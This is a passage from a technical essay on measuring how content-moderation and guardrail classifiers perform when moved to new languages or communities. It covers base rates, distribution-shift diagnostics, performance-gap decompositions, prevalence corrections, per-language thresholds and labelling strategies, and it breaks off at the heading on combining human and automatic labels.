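The second is that the classifier can make a mistake on each message in a conversation. With an FPR of 5% per message and independent errors, 40% of harmless ten-message conversations would contain at least one false alarm. At 1% it would be about 10%. Errors within a conversation are probably not independent, because its messages share a topic. False alarms would therefore cluster in fewer conversations, and people who regularly discuss a sensitive subject would get most of the false alarms.

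### What platforms publish about their own classifiers

HateDay and its successor test public classifiers, but platforms may use better models with more information about each user. Outsiders can study a deployed system through its effects. Tonneau and colleagues found that 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared five months after they were posted. After they adjusted for language and other characteristics, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and the confidence interval included zero.

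Removal rates ranged from 9% of hateful tweets in Portuguese (3 of 32) to 26% in English (15 of 58), but the samples were small and the differences between languages were not statistically significant. The audit shows that Twitter removed little of the hate, but removal rates don't measure its classifiers' TPR, because some users delete their own tweets, Twitter suspends accounts for other reasons, and the company may decide to keep a tweet that a classifier flagged.

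European law would seem to offer a more direct source. The European Commission says the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the "accuracy and rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, adds that very large platforms must break down both their moderation staff and the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

The law does not define accuracy, however. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the law specifies neither the data nor the correct labels for measuring accuracy, and that the literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when one class is rare. At a base rate of 0.3%, the example classifier labels about 95% of posts correctly, while a program that never flags anything labels about 99.7% correctly.

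Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the accuracy information published so far is essentially meaningless. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to report precision, recall or prevalence, although trust and safety teams calculate these internally. Meta publishes how many posts it acts against and how many users appeal successfully, but not its own estimate of precision. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, and some groups appeal less often than others. If speakers of one language appeal less often, the classifier will look more accurate in that language.

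Removal counts don't provide error rates either. According to INACH, a network of organizations against online hate, Instagram reported 716,246 removals of hate speech in one period, 89% of them made automatically, without human review. These numbers do not show how many of the removed posts were hateful or how many hateful posts remained. TikTok's moderator counts, 38 for Bulgarian and 29 for Croatian, show how much effort goes into moderation but not how often it makes mistakes.

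The reports have recently become easier to compare because platforms now use a common format. *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (European Commission, 2026) announced the first round, covering the second half of 2025. But *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight of the large platforms it examined. Those platforms also submitted 630 million records of individual moderation decisions to a separate public database in that half-year. The database doesn't help compare languages, because the DSA does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderated, as *Trading nuance for scale?* notes.

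Even carefully measured accuracy figures for each language could mislead if they report precision, the share of automatic removals that were correct. With the same TPR and FPR in both languages, the example classifier would have a precision of 10% in French and 2% in Portuguese because hateful tweets are rarer in Portuguese. A regulator who saw only those two numbers might order the platform to improve its Portuguese classifier, when the platform needs a higher threshold or more human review in Portuguese.

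## Finding out which difference caused the failure

If an evaluation fails to transfer to Portuguese only because hate is rare in Portuguese, a regulator who orders a better classifier has chosen the wrong repair. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a similar risk for companies that forecast demand by using a language model to simulate their customers. If the simulated panel contains too many young city dwellers, reweighting corrects the forecast. If the model also overestimates how likely they are to buy, reweighting leaves that error in place. Likewise, an operator can reweight a benchmark whose mix of topics is wrong for Hausa speakers, but reweighting won't fix a classifier that misclassifies Hausa slang.

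An operator can't identify the cause from unlabelled prompts alone. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic Projection Alignment* that infinitely many changes could have turned the source data into the target data unless we assume that something stayed the same. The operator can start with comparisons that take little work and narrow the possibilities, then run experiments that change one thing at a time.

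### Six checks, cheapest first

| Check | Data needed | What remains possible if it finds no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare topics and registers | Benchmark prompts and a random sample from the new community, both tagged | A difference in something nobody tagged |
| 2. Check overlap | The same prompts, described by language-neutral features | A rare kind of prompt with no counterpart, or features too coarse to show one |
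| 3. Compare score distributions | The classifier's scores on both sets | Changes that cancel out, or different labels for the same texts |
| 4. Measure the base rate | A random sample from the new community, labelled under the benchmark's policy | The same amount of harm, but of other kinds |
| 5. Compare labels | The same items, labelled by people from both communities | Disagreement about topics that these items don't cover |
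| 6. Compare translated and native wording | Pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request | Failures on requests that have no counterpart |

The first three checks need no harm labels, but a difference in class balance can distort them. If half of the benchmark is harmful and only 1% of real prompts are, the topics will differ even if both communities ask for the same things. The operator should then compare the new prompts with the benchmark's harmless half. These checks can therefore help explain a change in FPR, but they are little help in explaining a change in TPR.

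A large difference in topics may also be irrelevant. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, note that a variable can shift a lot without affecting performance, for example because the model hardly uses it. The differences worth investigating are those in prediction error modifiers, such as disguise in the earlier example. An operator who already has some labelled target data can start from the drop in performance instead. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first looks for subgroups in which performance has fallen sharply, then for a shift that explains the fall.

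The operator checks overlap by training a second model, a domain classifier, to predict whether an item came from the source or the target. This model should receive only language-neutral features, such as harm type and register, because with the raw text it would tell the two sets apart by language. If it still predicts the origin almost perfectly, the two sets have little overlap. The operator then can't meaningfully ask whether the same kind of item has a different label in the target, because *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that this change is ill-defined where the two populations don't overlap.

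A domain classifier can perform near chance even when the benchmark lacks some kinds of target prompts. Suppose 5% of Hausa prompts are of a kind missing from the benchmark and the rest have the same mix as the benchmark. If the test set has equal numbers of items from each side, the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 held-out items to distinguish that reliably from guessing. The operator should therefore also read the items that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target.

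Comparing score distributions requires smaller samples than using a domain classifier. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, created many kinds of shift in image datasets and compared ways of detecting them. The best method overall compared the existing classifier's scores on source and target images using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100 target images, it detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 21% for a domain classifier. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70% and 51%.

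Some detected shifts were harmless. For example, the sixes in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, slanted differently in the standard training and test sets, but this did not hurt accuracy. To find out whether a shift does harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that look most typical of the target data and checking the classifier's accuracy on them. They tested only images and left text to later work.

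### Why the flag rate cannot settle the cause

Operators always know how many items their classifier flags, which makes the flag rate a tempting diagnostic. But it combines three quantities:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

At a base rate π of 1%, the example classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 5.9% of prompts. Suppose it flags 12% in a new community. If its error rates are unchanged, the base rate there is 8.2%, 62% of the flags are correct, and the operator needs more moderators. If the base rate is still 1% and the TPR still 0.90, the FPR has risen to 11.2%, only 7.5% of the flags are correct, and the operator needs to reduce false positives.

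The flag rate can stay stable even when the classifier misses many more harmful prompts. If the base rate doubles to 2% while the TPR halves to 0.45, the classifier flags 5.8% of prompts, almost the same as before, but misses eleven times as many harmful ones.

The full distribution of scores contains more information than the flag rate, but it is ambiguous for the same reason. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) notes that a change in how images look can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

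### Checks that need annotators

Labelling a random sample resolves part of this ambiguity. If 20 of 2,000 prompts are harmful, the base rate is probably between 0.65% and 1.5%, and the 1,980 harmless prompts give a good estimate of the FPR. The TPR is still uncertain, because a classifier that catches 18 of the 20 harmful prompts could have an actual TPR anywhere from 0.70 to 0.97. The annotators should know the language and apply the benchmark's policy, so that a different standard of harm doesn't change the count.

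If the base rate has changed and both error rates match the benchmark, the operator has found a prevalence shift and can stop. Otherwise, the operator can use crossed annotation, in which both communities label the same items, to test whether they apply different standards. The operator then compares the disagreement between the communities with the disagreement between randomly mixed groups, as in CREHate. This is harder across languages than in CREHate, whose posts were all in English, because both groups must be able to read the items. Either one group judges translations, or the annotators are bilingual and may judge items differently from neighbours who speak only Hausa.

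Sometimes each community has labelled only its own items. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) offers a partial substitute for crossed annotation. One model guesses an item's origin from its features x, and another guesses it from the features and the label y. The difference between their prediction errors, measured as cross-entropy (CE), is

D = CE(origin | x) − CE(origin | x, y).

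If knowing the label doesn't help guess the origin, D is zero and covariate shift can explain the whole difference between the datasets. Suppose two communities send the same mix of prompts but consistently disagree about 5% of them. The label then reveals the origin of those 5%, and D is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

This method also depends on overlap. If x is the raw text, English and Hausa items are so easy to tell apart that the language label adds no information, and D is zero even if the communities disagree about everything. With coarser features, D can be positive because the features omit something relevant, so a positive D does not prove that the communities' standards differ.

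To test whether wording caused the failure, the operator needs each harmful request in English, in literal translation and in local wording, as in LoDNA. Annotators should confirm that all three versions are requests for the same thing. A drop in TPR from the literal to the local version then indicates a manifestation shift. If TPR drops from the English to the literal version, an item-level analysis like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on chatbot refusals can show whether a few bad translations are responsible.

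### Separating two shifts automatically

Roschewitz and colleagues can often distinguish a prevalence shift from a covariate shift in medical images without labels from the new hospital. They use one test that compares the diagnostic model's scores and another that compares general image features from a separate model trained without diagnostic labels. Both tests are needed because, on chest X-rays, the score test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, while feature tests missed more than half of the changes in prevalence.

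If either test finds a difference, the method continues as follows:

1. Estimate the new prevalence from the scores, assuming that diseased and healthy images each look as before.
2. Resample the reference images to match that prevalence.
3. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, the cause is a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift. Compare the scores too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, the prevalence has also changed.

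The researchers tested the method on shifts they created by resampling existing datasets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, so they knew the correct answer in each case. With 500 test images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of changes of scanner or image source. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts.

The method would work on prompts only if the features were language-neutral and the sample contained enough harmful prompts to affect the tests. Without language-neutral features, every comparison between languages would indicate covariate shift. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 500 prompts contains about five harmful ones.

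Harmful prompts would also have to look the same as before. The paper's formal definition of prevalence shift instead holds constant the chance of disease given the image, but the estimate in step 1 requires each class to keep its appearance. Suppose that 10% of prompts are harmful in both communities, but local slang lowers the TPR from 0.90 to 0.60. The classifier then flags 10.5% of prompts. An operator who assumes the old error rates would infer a base rate of 6.5% and conclude that harmful prompts are less common in this community, when the classifier is actually missing more of them.

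Finally, both communities would have to label alike, because the method uses no target labels and can't detect annotation shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists simultaneous changes in imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease rates as an unresolved problem. Comparable changes normally occur together between language communities.

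### Splitting a performance gap into parts

Once an operator has labelled data from both communities, they can ask how much each difference contributed to the failure. Economists have long asked the same question about income gaps. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition splits the gap between two groups into a part due to different characteristics, such as education, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics.

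Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do the same for a model's errors. They compare the populations on a shared mix of items, which gives most weight to kinds of item that are common in both. If p(z) and q(z) are the shares of kind z in the source and the target, its share in the shared mix is proportional to

p(z) × q(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

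In practice, a domain classifier supplies the weights, and items whose origin is hard to guess count most.

Take the earlier example of blunt harmful prompts and prompts disguised as fiction, and suppose that the classifier now also catches fewer of each kind in the new community:

| Kind of prompt | Source share | Target share | Shared mix | Caught in source | Caught in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
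| Blunt | 50% | 20% | 32% | 98% | 90% |
| Disguised | 50% | 80% | 68% | 82% | 70% |

The TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.74, and the decomposition splits this drop of 0.16 into three steps:

- From the source mix to the shared mix, with the source's catch rates: 0.90 to 0.87. This part comes from an increase in hard but familiar prompts.
- From the source's catch rates to the target's, on the shared mix: 0.87 to 0.76. This part comes from worse performance on the same kinds of prompt.
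- From the shared mix to the target mix, with the target's catch rates: 0.76 to 0.74. This part comes from prompts that are rare or missing in the source.

Reweighting the benchmark would show only the effect of the mix of prompts. The middle step, 0.11, combines everything that differs within a kind of prompt, including language, wording and labels. The operator still needs the experiments on labels and wording to separate their effects.

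A large middle step can also come from a missing feature. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 points of the loss to people with the same recorded characteristics having different chances of employment in the two states. But they had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. A model that included it, still trained only in West Virginia, reached 70% in Maryland. For a guardrail, an apparent difference in standards may likewise disappear once someone records whether each prompt is a joke.

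The choice of features can also change how much of the accuracy loss is attributed to each part. In a test on satellite images, an ordinary model lost about 7 points of accuracy on newer images, nearly all of it because the mix of images had changed. A second model, trained to make old and new images look alike internally, lost about as much, but 5.3 points of its loss came from the middle step. A classifier that represents English and Hausa almost identically could show the same pattern, with a small measured difference in mix and many errors within each kind of prompt.

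The method applies only to measures that are averages over items, such as accuracy or the share of harmful prompts missed, so it does not apply to F1. It compares two populations at a time and is invalid if they share no items.

Feng and colleagues break these parts down by individual variable, with confidence intervals. Their example is a model that predicts hospital readmission and does worse on heart-failure patients. Retraining may help if certain diagnoses are more common because the patients are sicker, but if staff just record those diagnoses differently, changing the hospital's record-keeping may work better.

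### When the order changes the answer

Suppose that a classifier tested on American English prompts fails among English speakers in Nigeria. Both groups can read the same texts, so the operator rewrites each request in local wording and has annotators from both countries label every version. The results are hypothetical TPRs:

| | Source labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source wording | 0.90 | 0.80 |
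| Target wording | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The total drop is 0.30. If the wording changes first, it accounts for 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, and the labels account for the other 0.18. If the labels change first, they account for 0.10, and the wording accounts for 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the two changes together lower the score by 0.08 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because Nigerian annotators recognize threats in local expressions that both the American annotators and the classifier miss.

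The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, averages each player's contribution over all possible orders. Wording gets (0.12 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.16 and labels get (0.10 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.14. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to models whose performance drops in a new setting. It treats the mechanisms in a causal diagram as the players and reweights the source data to estimate performance for every combination of old and new mechanisms.

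The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the American Midwest and used in the South. Patients' ages accounted for 29.5% of the increase in error. They had removed older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age should matter. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the performance gap by 36.6%.

Reweighting requires the two communities' data to overlap, and the attribution depends on the assumed causal diagram. Zhang, Singh and colleagues give an example in which the same loss of performance is entirely due to the label if the label causes the feature, and entirely due to the feature if the feature causes the label. An operator who has tested all four combinations of wording and labels doesn't need to reweight, but still has to decide what to use the results for.

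The gain from a specific change is more useful for choosing a repair than the average of 0.16. If the operator has adopted Nigerian labels, a classifier that handled local wording as well as American wording would raise the TPR by 0.20, from 0.60 to 0.80. If the operator keeps the American policy, the same improvement would raise the TPR by only 0.12.

Small samples can make the split unreliable. With 200 harmful prompts in each cell and independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for the extra 0.08 runs from about −0.03 to 0.19, so the order might not matter. Using the same requests in every cell should narrow this interval, since the cells will share many of their errors.

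### A health benchmark taken apart

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) carried out a decomposition of this kind in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, published in May. They re-analysed a randomized trial in which members of the public used language models as medical assistants. On the benchmark, where doctors had written complete descriptions of each case, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. The researchers then relaxed the benchmark's assumptions one after another:

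| Setting | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written prompts | 95% | |
| Single prompts written by patients | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversations of several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| The trial, where users made the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

The final figure was no better than that of participants without access to a language model.

Raman and colleagues call the first two assumptions task assumptions. These can be tested with conversation data and together account for 31 of the 61 points, so a better benchmark could have predicted about half of the gap. The researchers attribute the other 30 points to outcome assumptions, such as the assumption that users follow the model's advice. Testing these requires studies of what people do.

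They warn that each assumption's contribution depends on the order in which they relaxed the assumptions, although the total for the task assumptions does not. They treat the numbers as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first and don't expect them to hold for other cases. The 12 and 19 points come from only one order, so introducing conversations before patient-written prompts might have reversed their ranking.

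The 30 points are also a remainder. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a similar procedure for credit scoring. The procedure tests for a changed mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes whatever is left to deterioration of the model. Such a remainder includes everything the earlier steps missed or measured badly. An operator who blames "culture" for the part of a gap that translation can't explain makes the same kind of inference without testing culture directly.

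### What an assumption card would record

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark builders publish a BenchmarkCard, a short list of factual answers about how they made the test. Anyone using the benchmark then adds a column on whether each assumption holds in their own setting. Nobody has shown that such cards improve decisions. The researchers argue that testing assumptions doesn't take too many resources, because task assumptions need only a few samples from real use. This is optimistic for guardrails, because a random sample contains so few harmful prompts.

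A card for a hypothetical English guardrail benchmark, translated into Hausa, might look like this:

| Question | Builder's answer | Does it hold for this operator's Hausa-speaking users? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompts? | American contractors; a program translated them | No. Users write their own and mix in English |
| Which topics and registers are included? | Fourteen harm types in equal numbers, formal prose | No. A sample of user prompts is mostly informal |
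| Did the text or the label come first? | The label; contractors wrote prompts for each harm type | No. Annotators label prompts that users have already written |
| Whose judgment do the labels express? | Five Americans per prompt, applying a written policy | Unknown. No Hausa speaker has labelled the same items |
| What share is harmful? | Half, by design | No. The base rate in a random sample was about 1% |
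| Did the builder remove borderline items? | Yes | No. Users send many |
| What happens after a flag? | The test counts the flag as final | No. A moderator reviews it |

The most useful entry for planning is "unknown", which here means Hausa speakers still have to label some of the benchmark's items. The operator's column should also give the date behind each answer, because the topics people ask about will change, and the sample size, because a "yes" based on 50 prompts is little better than "unknown".

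## What further data makes a transfer legitimate

Some gaps on an assumption card cost far more to fill than others. An operator who already serves Hausa speakers has unlabelled prompts for free, while measuring the TPR directly may take 10,000 human labels. Cheap data supports a claim only when combined with strong assumptions, and labels replace some of those assumptions with measurements.

### Unlabelled prompts

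When two communities differ only in their mix of prompts, an operator can correct a score with unlabelled prompts from the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues turn their two conditions, the same outcome given the features and overlap, into a procedure called inverse-odds weighting:

1. Pool the labelled source items with the unlabelled target prompts, and train a model to estimate the probability that an item with features x came from the target.
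2. Give every source item the weight w(x) = P(target | x) / P(source | x), so that items typical of the target count most.
3. Recalculate the metric with these weights. TPR becomes the total weight of the flagged harmful items divided by the total weight of all harmful items.

Suppose the source data is a random sample of 10,000 prompts from American users, with 8,000 plain requests and 2,000 requests for fiction. Each kind includes 50 harmful prompts. The classifier catches 49 of the plain ones and 41 of those disguised as fiction, so its TPR is 0.90. An unlabelled sample of 10,000 English prompts from Nigerian users has 5,000 of each kind. The weights are 5,000/8,000 = 0.625 for plain requests and 5,000/2,000 = 2.5 for fiction, and the estimated TPR in Nigeria is

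(49 × 0.625 + 41 × 2.5) / (50 × 0.625 + 50 × 2.5) = 0.85.

The same weights give a Nigerian base rate of 1.6%, compared with 1.0% in the American sample. Both figures depend on the assumption that requests for fiction are harmful equally often in the two countries. A curated benchmark can't support that assumption, so the source data should be a random sample of real traffic.

The method becomes less reliable as overlap shrinks. If only 100 of the American prompts asked for fiction and three of those were harmful, each would get a weight of 50, and those three would determine most of the estimate. The effective sample size, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, shows that the 53 harmful prompts would carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones. If the American sample contained no fiction, the estimate would be 0.98, the rate for plain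 requests. The only warning would be that the weights add up to 5,000 instead of about 10,000, the number of target prompts.

Between English and Hausa, the result also depends on the assumption that items with the same language-neutral features have the same error rate in both languages, and weighting can't test that assumption. Steingrimsson and colleagues demonstrate the method only on simulated data.

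### Counts of flags

An operator who can't describe the prompts can still count the flags. Under a pure prevalence shift TPR and FPR carry over, so the flag rate depends only on the base rate π, and

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and epidemiologists named it after them. If the example classifier flags 6% of local prompts, the estimated base rate is 0.01/0.85 = 1.2%. But if the FPR in the new community is 5.5%, the base rate is half that, and if the FPR is 6%, the base rate is zero and every flag is a false positive.

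Collecting more local prompts doesn't solve this problem. If the classifier flagged 50 of 1,000 harmless benchmark prompts, its FPR could be anywhere from about 3.8% to 6.5%. If it then flags 6% of local prompts, the base rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.6%, even if the operator counted flags on millions of prompts.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same imprecision. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for misclassification lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which another study had measured in only 32 people without HIV.

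When the flag rate is lower than the assumed FPR, the formula gives a negative base rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in peer reviews, sets such results to zero. Doing the same for a guardrail would discard a useful warning because, as Edwards and colleagues point out, an impossible estimate may mean that the error rates do not apply to the new population. For example, if an operator assumes an FPR of 5% but the classifier flags only 3% of Hausa prompts, its FPR on Hausa is not 5%.

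*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when TPR is close to FPR, because the denominator approaches zero. Llama-Guard-3-1B flagged harmful and harmless items in BabelSafe about equally often, so its flags there contain no information about the base rate. The formula also cannot help if the classifier flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check of a company's AI agents reported no defects in a batch that contained some.

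Scores contain more information than flags. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the base rate by repeating two steps. They begin with the source's base rate π_0 and convert every score s into the probability that it would represent at the current estimate π:

s′ = (π/π_0) s / [(π/π_0) s + ((1 − π)/(1 − π_0)) (1 − s)].

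The average of the converted scores is the next estimate of π, and the process repeats until the estimate stops changing. The conversion can change a score a lot. On a balanced benchmark, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm, but at a base rate of 1% the same score means about an 8% chance.

In tests on artificial data, a model trained on balanced classes estimated a true base rate of 20% as 21.4%. It estimated a true rate of 10% as 14.7%, while the version that only counts decisions gave 18.1%. Saerens and colleagues did not go below 10% in this test. A five-point error would make the method useless for a platform where 1% of prompts are harmful.

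*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the count of decisions to any number of classes. This would suit guardrails that sort prompts into harm categories, though the paper's experiments used images. The method is to measure how often the classifier gives each verdict to each true class in the source data, then find the class frequencies that would reproduce the mix of verdicts it gives in the target. This works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as it does not confuse two classes completely. But every class in the target must occur in the source, and examples of each class must look as they did there.

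All of these corrections take the error rates as given, so they can support a claim about precision but provide no evidence that the TPR has carried over.

### Mostly harmless traffic

If an operator knows that harmful prompts are rare, the flag rate approximates the FPR. In the earlier case where the example classifier flags 12% of prompts, a base rate of at most 1% means the FPR is between 11% and about 12%, whatever the TPR. The script may be one cause of such an increase, since *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a shortcut by which non-Latin script alone raises a guardrail's score for unsafe content.

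The operator can bring the FPR back down by setting a separate threshold for the language. For example, the operator can score 2,000 local prompts and set the threshold to flag only the 100 with the highest scores, which is 5% of them. The FPR is then slightly below 5%, because some of the 100 flagged prompts are harmful.

The harmful prompts matter more when the target FPR is low. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of all traffic, more than half of the flags will be correct. With bell-shaped scores, the FPR is then about 0.4% and the TPR is 0.61, compared with a TPR of 0.73 at a true FPR of 1%. The operator can avoid this loss by labelling the highest-scoring prompts and removing the harmful ones before setting the threshold.

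In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested a separate threshold for each language on programs that detect watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in AI-written text. They set each threshold using only unmarked text, the equivalent of harmless prompts for a safety classifier. For one combination of watermark and language model, a single threshold shared by eleven languages detected no marked texts in any language. Yet a marked text had a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than an unmarked one, so the scores still separated the two well. Separate thresholds raised the average true positive rate (TPR) from zero to 0.80.

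The researchers could confirm the improvement because they could generate marked text in every language. A guardrail operator with only harmless Hausa prompts can't run the same kind of check. Suppose the FPR in Hausa is 12% because every prompt, harmful or harmless, gets a higher score than in English. Resetting the threshold to give an FPR of 5% then restores the TPR of 0.90. If only the harmless prompts score higher, the same new threshold gives a TPR of 0.79, again assuming bell-shaped scores. The harmless prompts have the same scores in both cases, so the operator can't use them to tell which TPR the new threshold gives.

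The reset FPR is uncertain. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) set thresholds for a nominal FPR of 5% on 20 random splits of its data, with 200 items for calibration and 800 for testing. The measured FPR ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. Chance alone would produce roughly this much variation in samples of that size, so an operator can halve the spread by using about four times as many prompts.

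A threshold fitted exactly to an error target also has no safety margin. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial classifiers. For each language, they used half of the requests to choose a threshold at which 5% of the automatic decisions would be wrong, then tested it on the other half. The average error rate in the test was close to 5%, but the rate exceeded 5% in about half of all cases. Even with separate thresholds, the share of requests handled automatically was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Setting the same error target for every language shifted the inequality from error rates to the share of requests that a person had to handle.

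More calibration data doesn't protect against new kinds of input. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, adjusted a guardrail designed to detect copied malicious instructions in messages between AI agents. The new threshold raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies. On 192 replies to differently worded requests, with source records in a new format, it flagged 7.8% for one language model and 35.9% for another. Meanwhile, the number of harmful outputs it caught fell from 11 of 19 to one. The study concerns a simple classifier based on textual overlap, and half of its legitimate tasks called for copying, so the percentages don't apply to other guardrails. But the failure occurred without a change of language. An operator who resets a threshold using current Hausa prompts should check it again when users start asking about new topics.

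### A small random sample with labels

With labelled prompts from the target community, the operator can measure the TPR instead of assuming it. Harmful prompts are rare, so a precise estimate takes many labels. At a base rate of 0.3%, 10,000 random prompts contain about 30 harmful ones, and if the classifier catches 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from roughly 74% to 97%. The same sample gives the FPR to within half a percentage point. To measure the TPR to within five points, the operator would need about 140 harmful prompts, which means labelling some 46,000 random prompts.

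Comparing the TPR of two languages takes even more data. If the TPR is 0.90 in one language and 0.80 in the other, a study needs about 200 harmful prompts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At this base rate, finding that many means labelling over 65,000 prompts in each language.

Checking a ranking takes somewhat less data, because both classifiers can process the same prompts and only their disagreements count. But 30 harmful prompts may be too few even when one classifier looks clearly better. If it catches five that the other misses, and misses none that the other catches, two equally good classifiers would produce a result this lopsided about 6% of the time.

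These numbers may seem high to anyone who has calibrated other text classifiers. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) reports that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough to set the threshold at which a classifier of African news and tweets should hand a text to a person. A shared threshold had kept the correct topic among the classifier's candidate answers for only 77.5% of Somali articles, against a target of 90%. Separate thresholds brought every language close to 90%, but a person then had to read 43% of the Somali articles.

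However, news topics are all fairly common. When harm is rare, a guardrail that never flags anything would meet a 90% target for overall accuracy. A guardrail needs a separate target for harmful prompts, but a random sample of 200 labeled prompts would usually include at most one harmful prompt.

### Choosing which prompts to label

Human reviewers already look at flagged prompts, which makes it tempting to use only their labels. These give the precision, but a missed prompt never reaches a reviewer. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

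- The scan is abnormal for 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.
- The scan is normal for 400 patients. Of these, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the five missed cancers were among only 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. At that rate, all 400 patients with normal scans would have about 50 cancers. Scaled up in the same way, the 50 detected cancers represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57%.

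This correction is fragile, because each missed case found represents many others. If the biopsies had found one missed cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. The same problem arises with 10,000 prompts at a base rate of 0.3%. The example classifier flags about 525 of them, including 27 harmful ones, and misses three harmful ones. An operator who labels all the flagged prompts and 500 of the unflagged ones will probably find none of the three and conclude that the TPR is 100%. If the operator finds one, it represents 19 prompts, and the estimated TPR drops to 59%.

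A better plan is to divide the prompts by score, label a random sample from each band, and count each labelled prompt as many times as necessary to represent its band. Wei and colleagues propose this for platforms that have to report recall. The table shows how it could work for 100,000 prompts, of which 300 are harmful and the classifier catches 270:

| Score band | Prompts | Labelled | Harmful prompts found | Each represents | Estimated harmful prompts |
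|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 5,255 | 1,000 | 51 | 5.3 | 268 |
| Just below it | 15,000 | 4,000 | 7 | 3.8 | 26 |
| Far below it | 79,745 | 5,000 | 0 | 15.9 | 0 |

The estimated TPR is 268/294 = 0.91. If 27 of the 30 missed prompts score just below the threshold and three far below it, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for 10,000 labels on random prompts. The gain was larger in a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), where sampling 60 items from each of ten score bands reduced the standard deviation of the estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014.

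Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier can make this method less efficient but can't bias it, because people assign the labels. For a new language, the loss of efficiency could be serious. If the classifier fails to recognize local slang and gives all 30 missed prompts very low scores, the standard error in this example rises to about 6.4 points, which is worse than labeling randomly chosen prompts. The operator can guard against this by sorting the prompts with a different model that handles the language better.

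### Combining human and automatic labels

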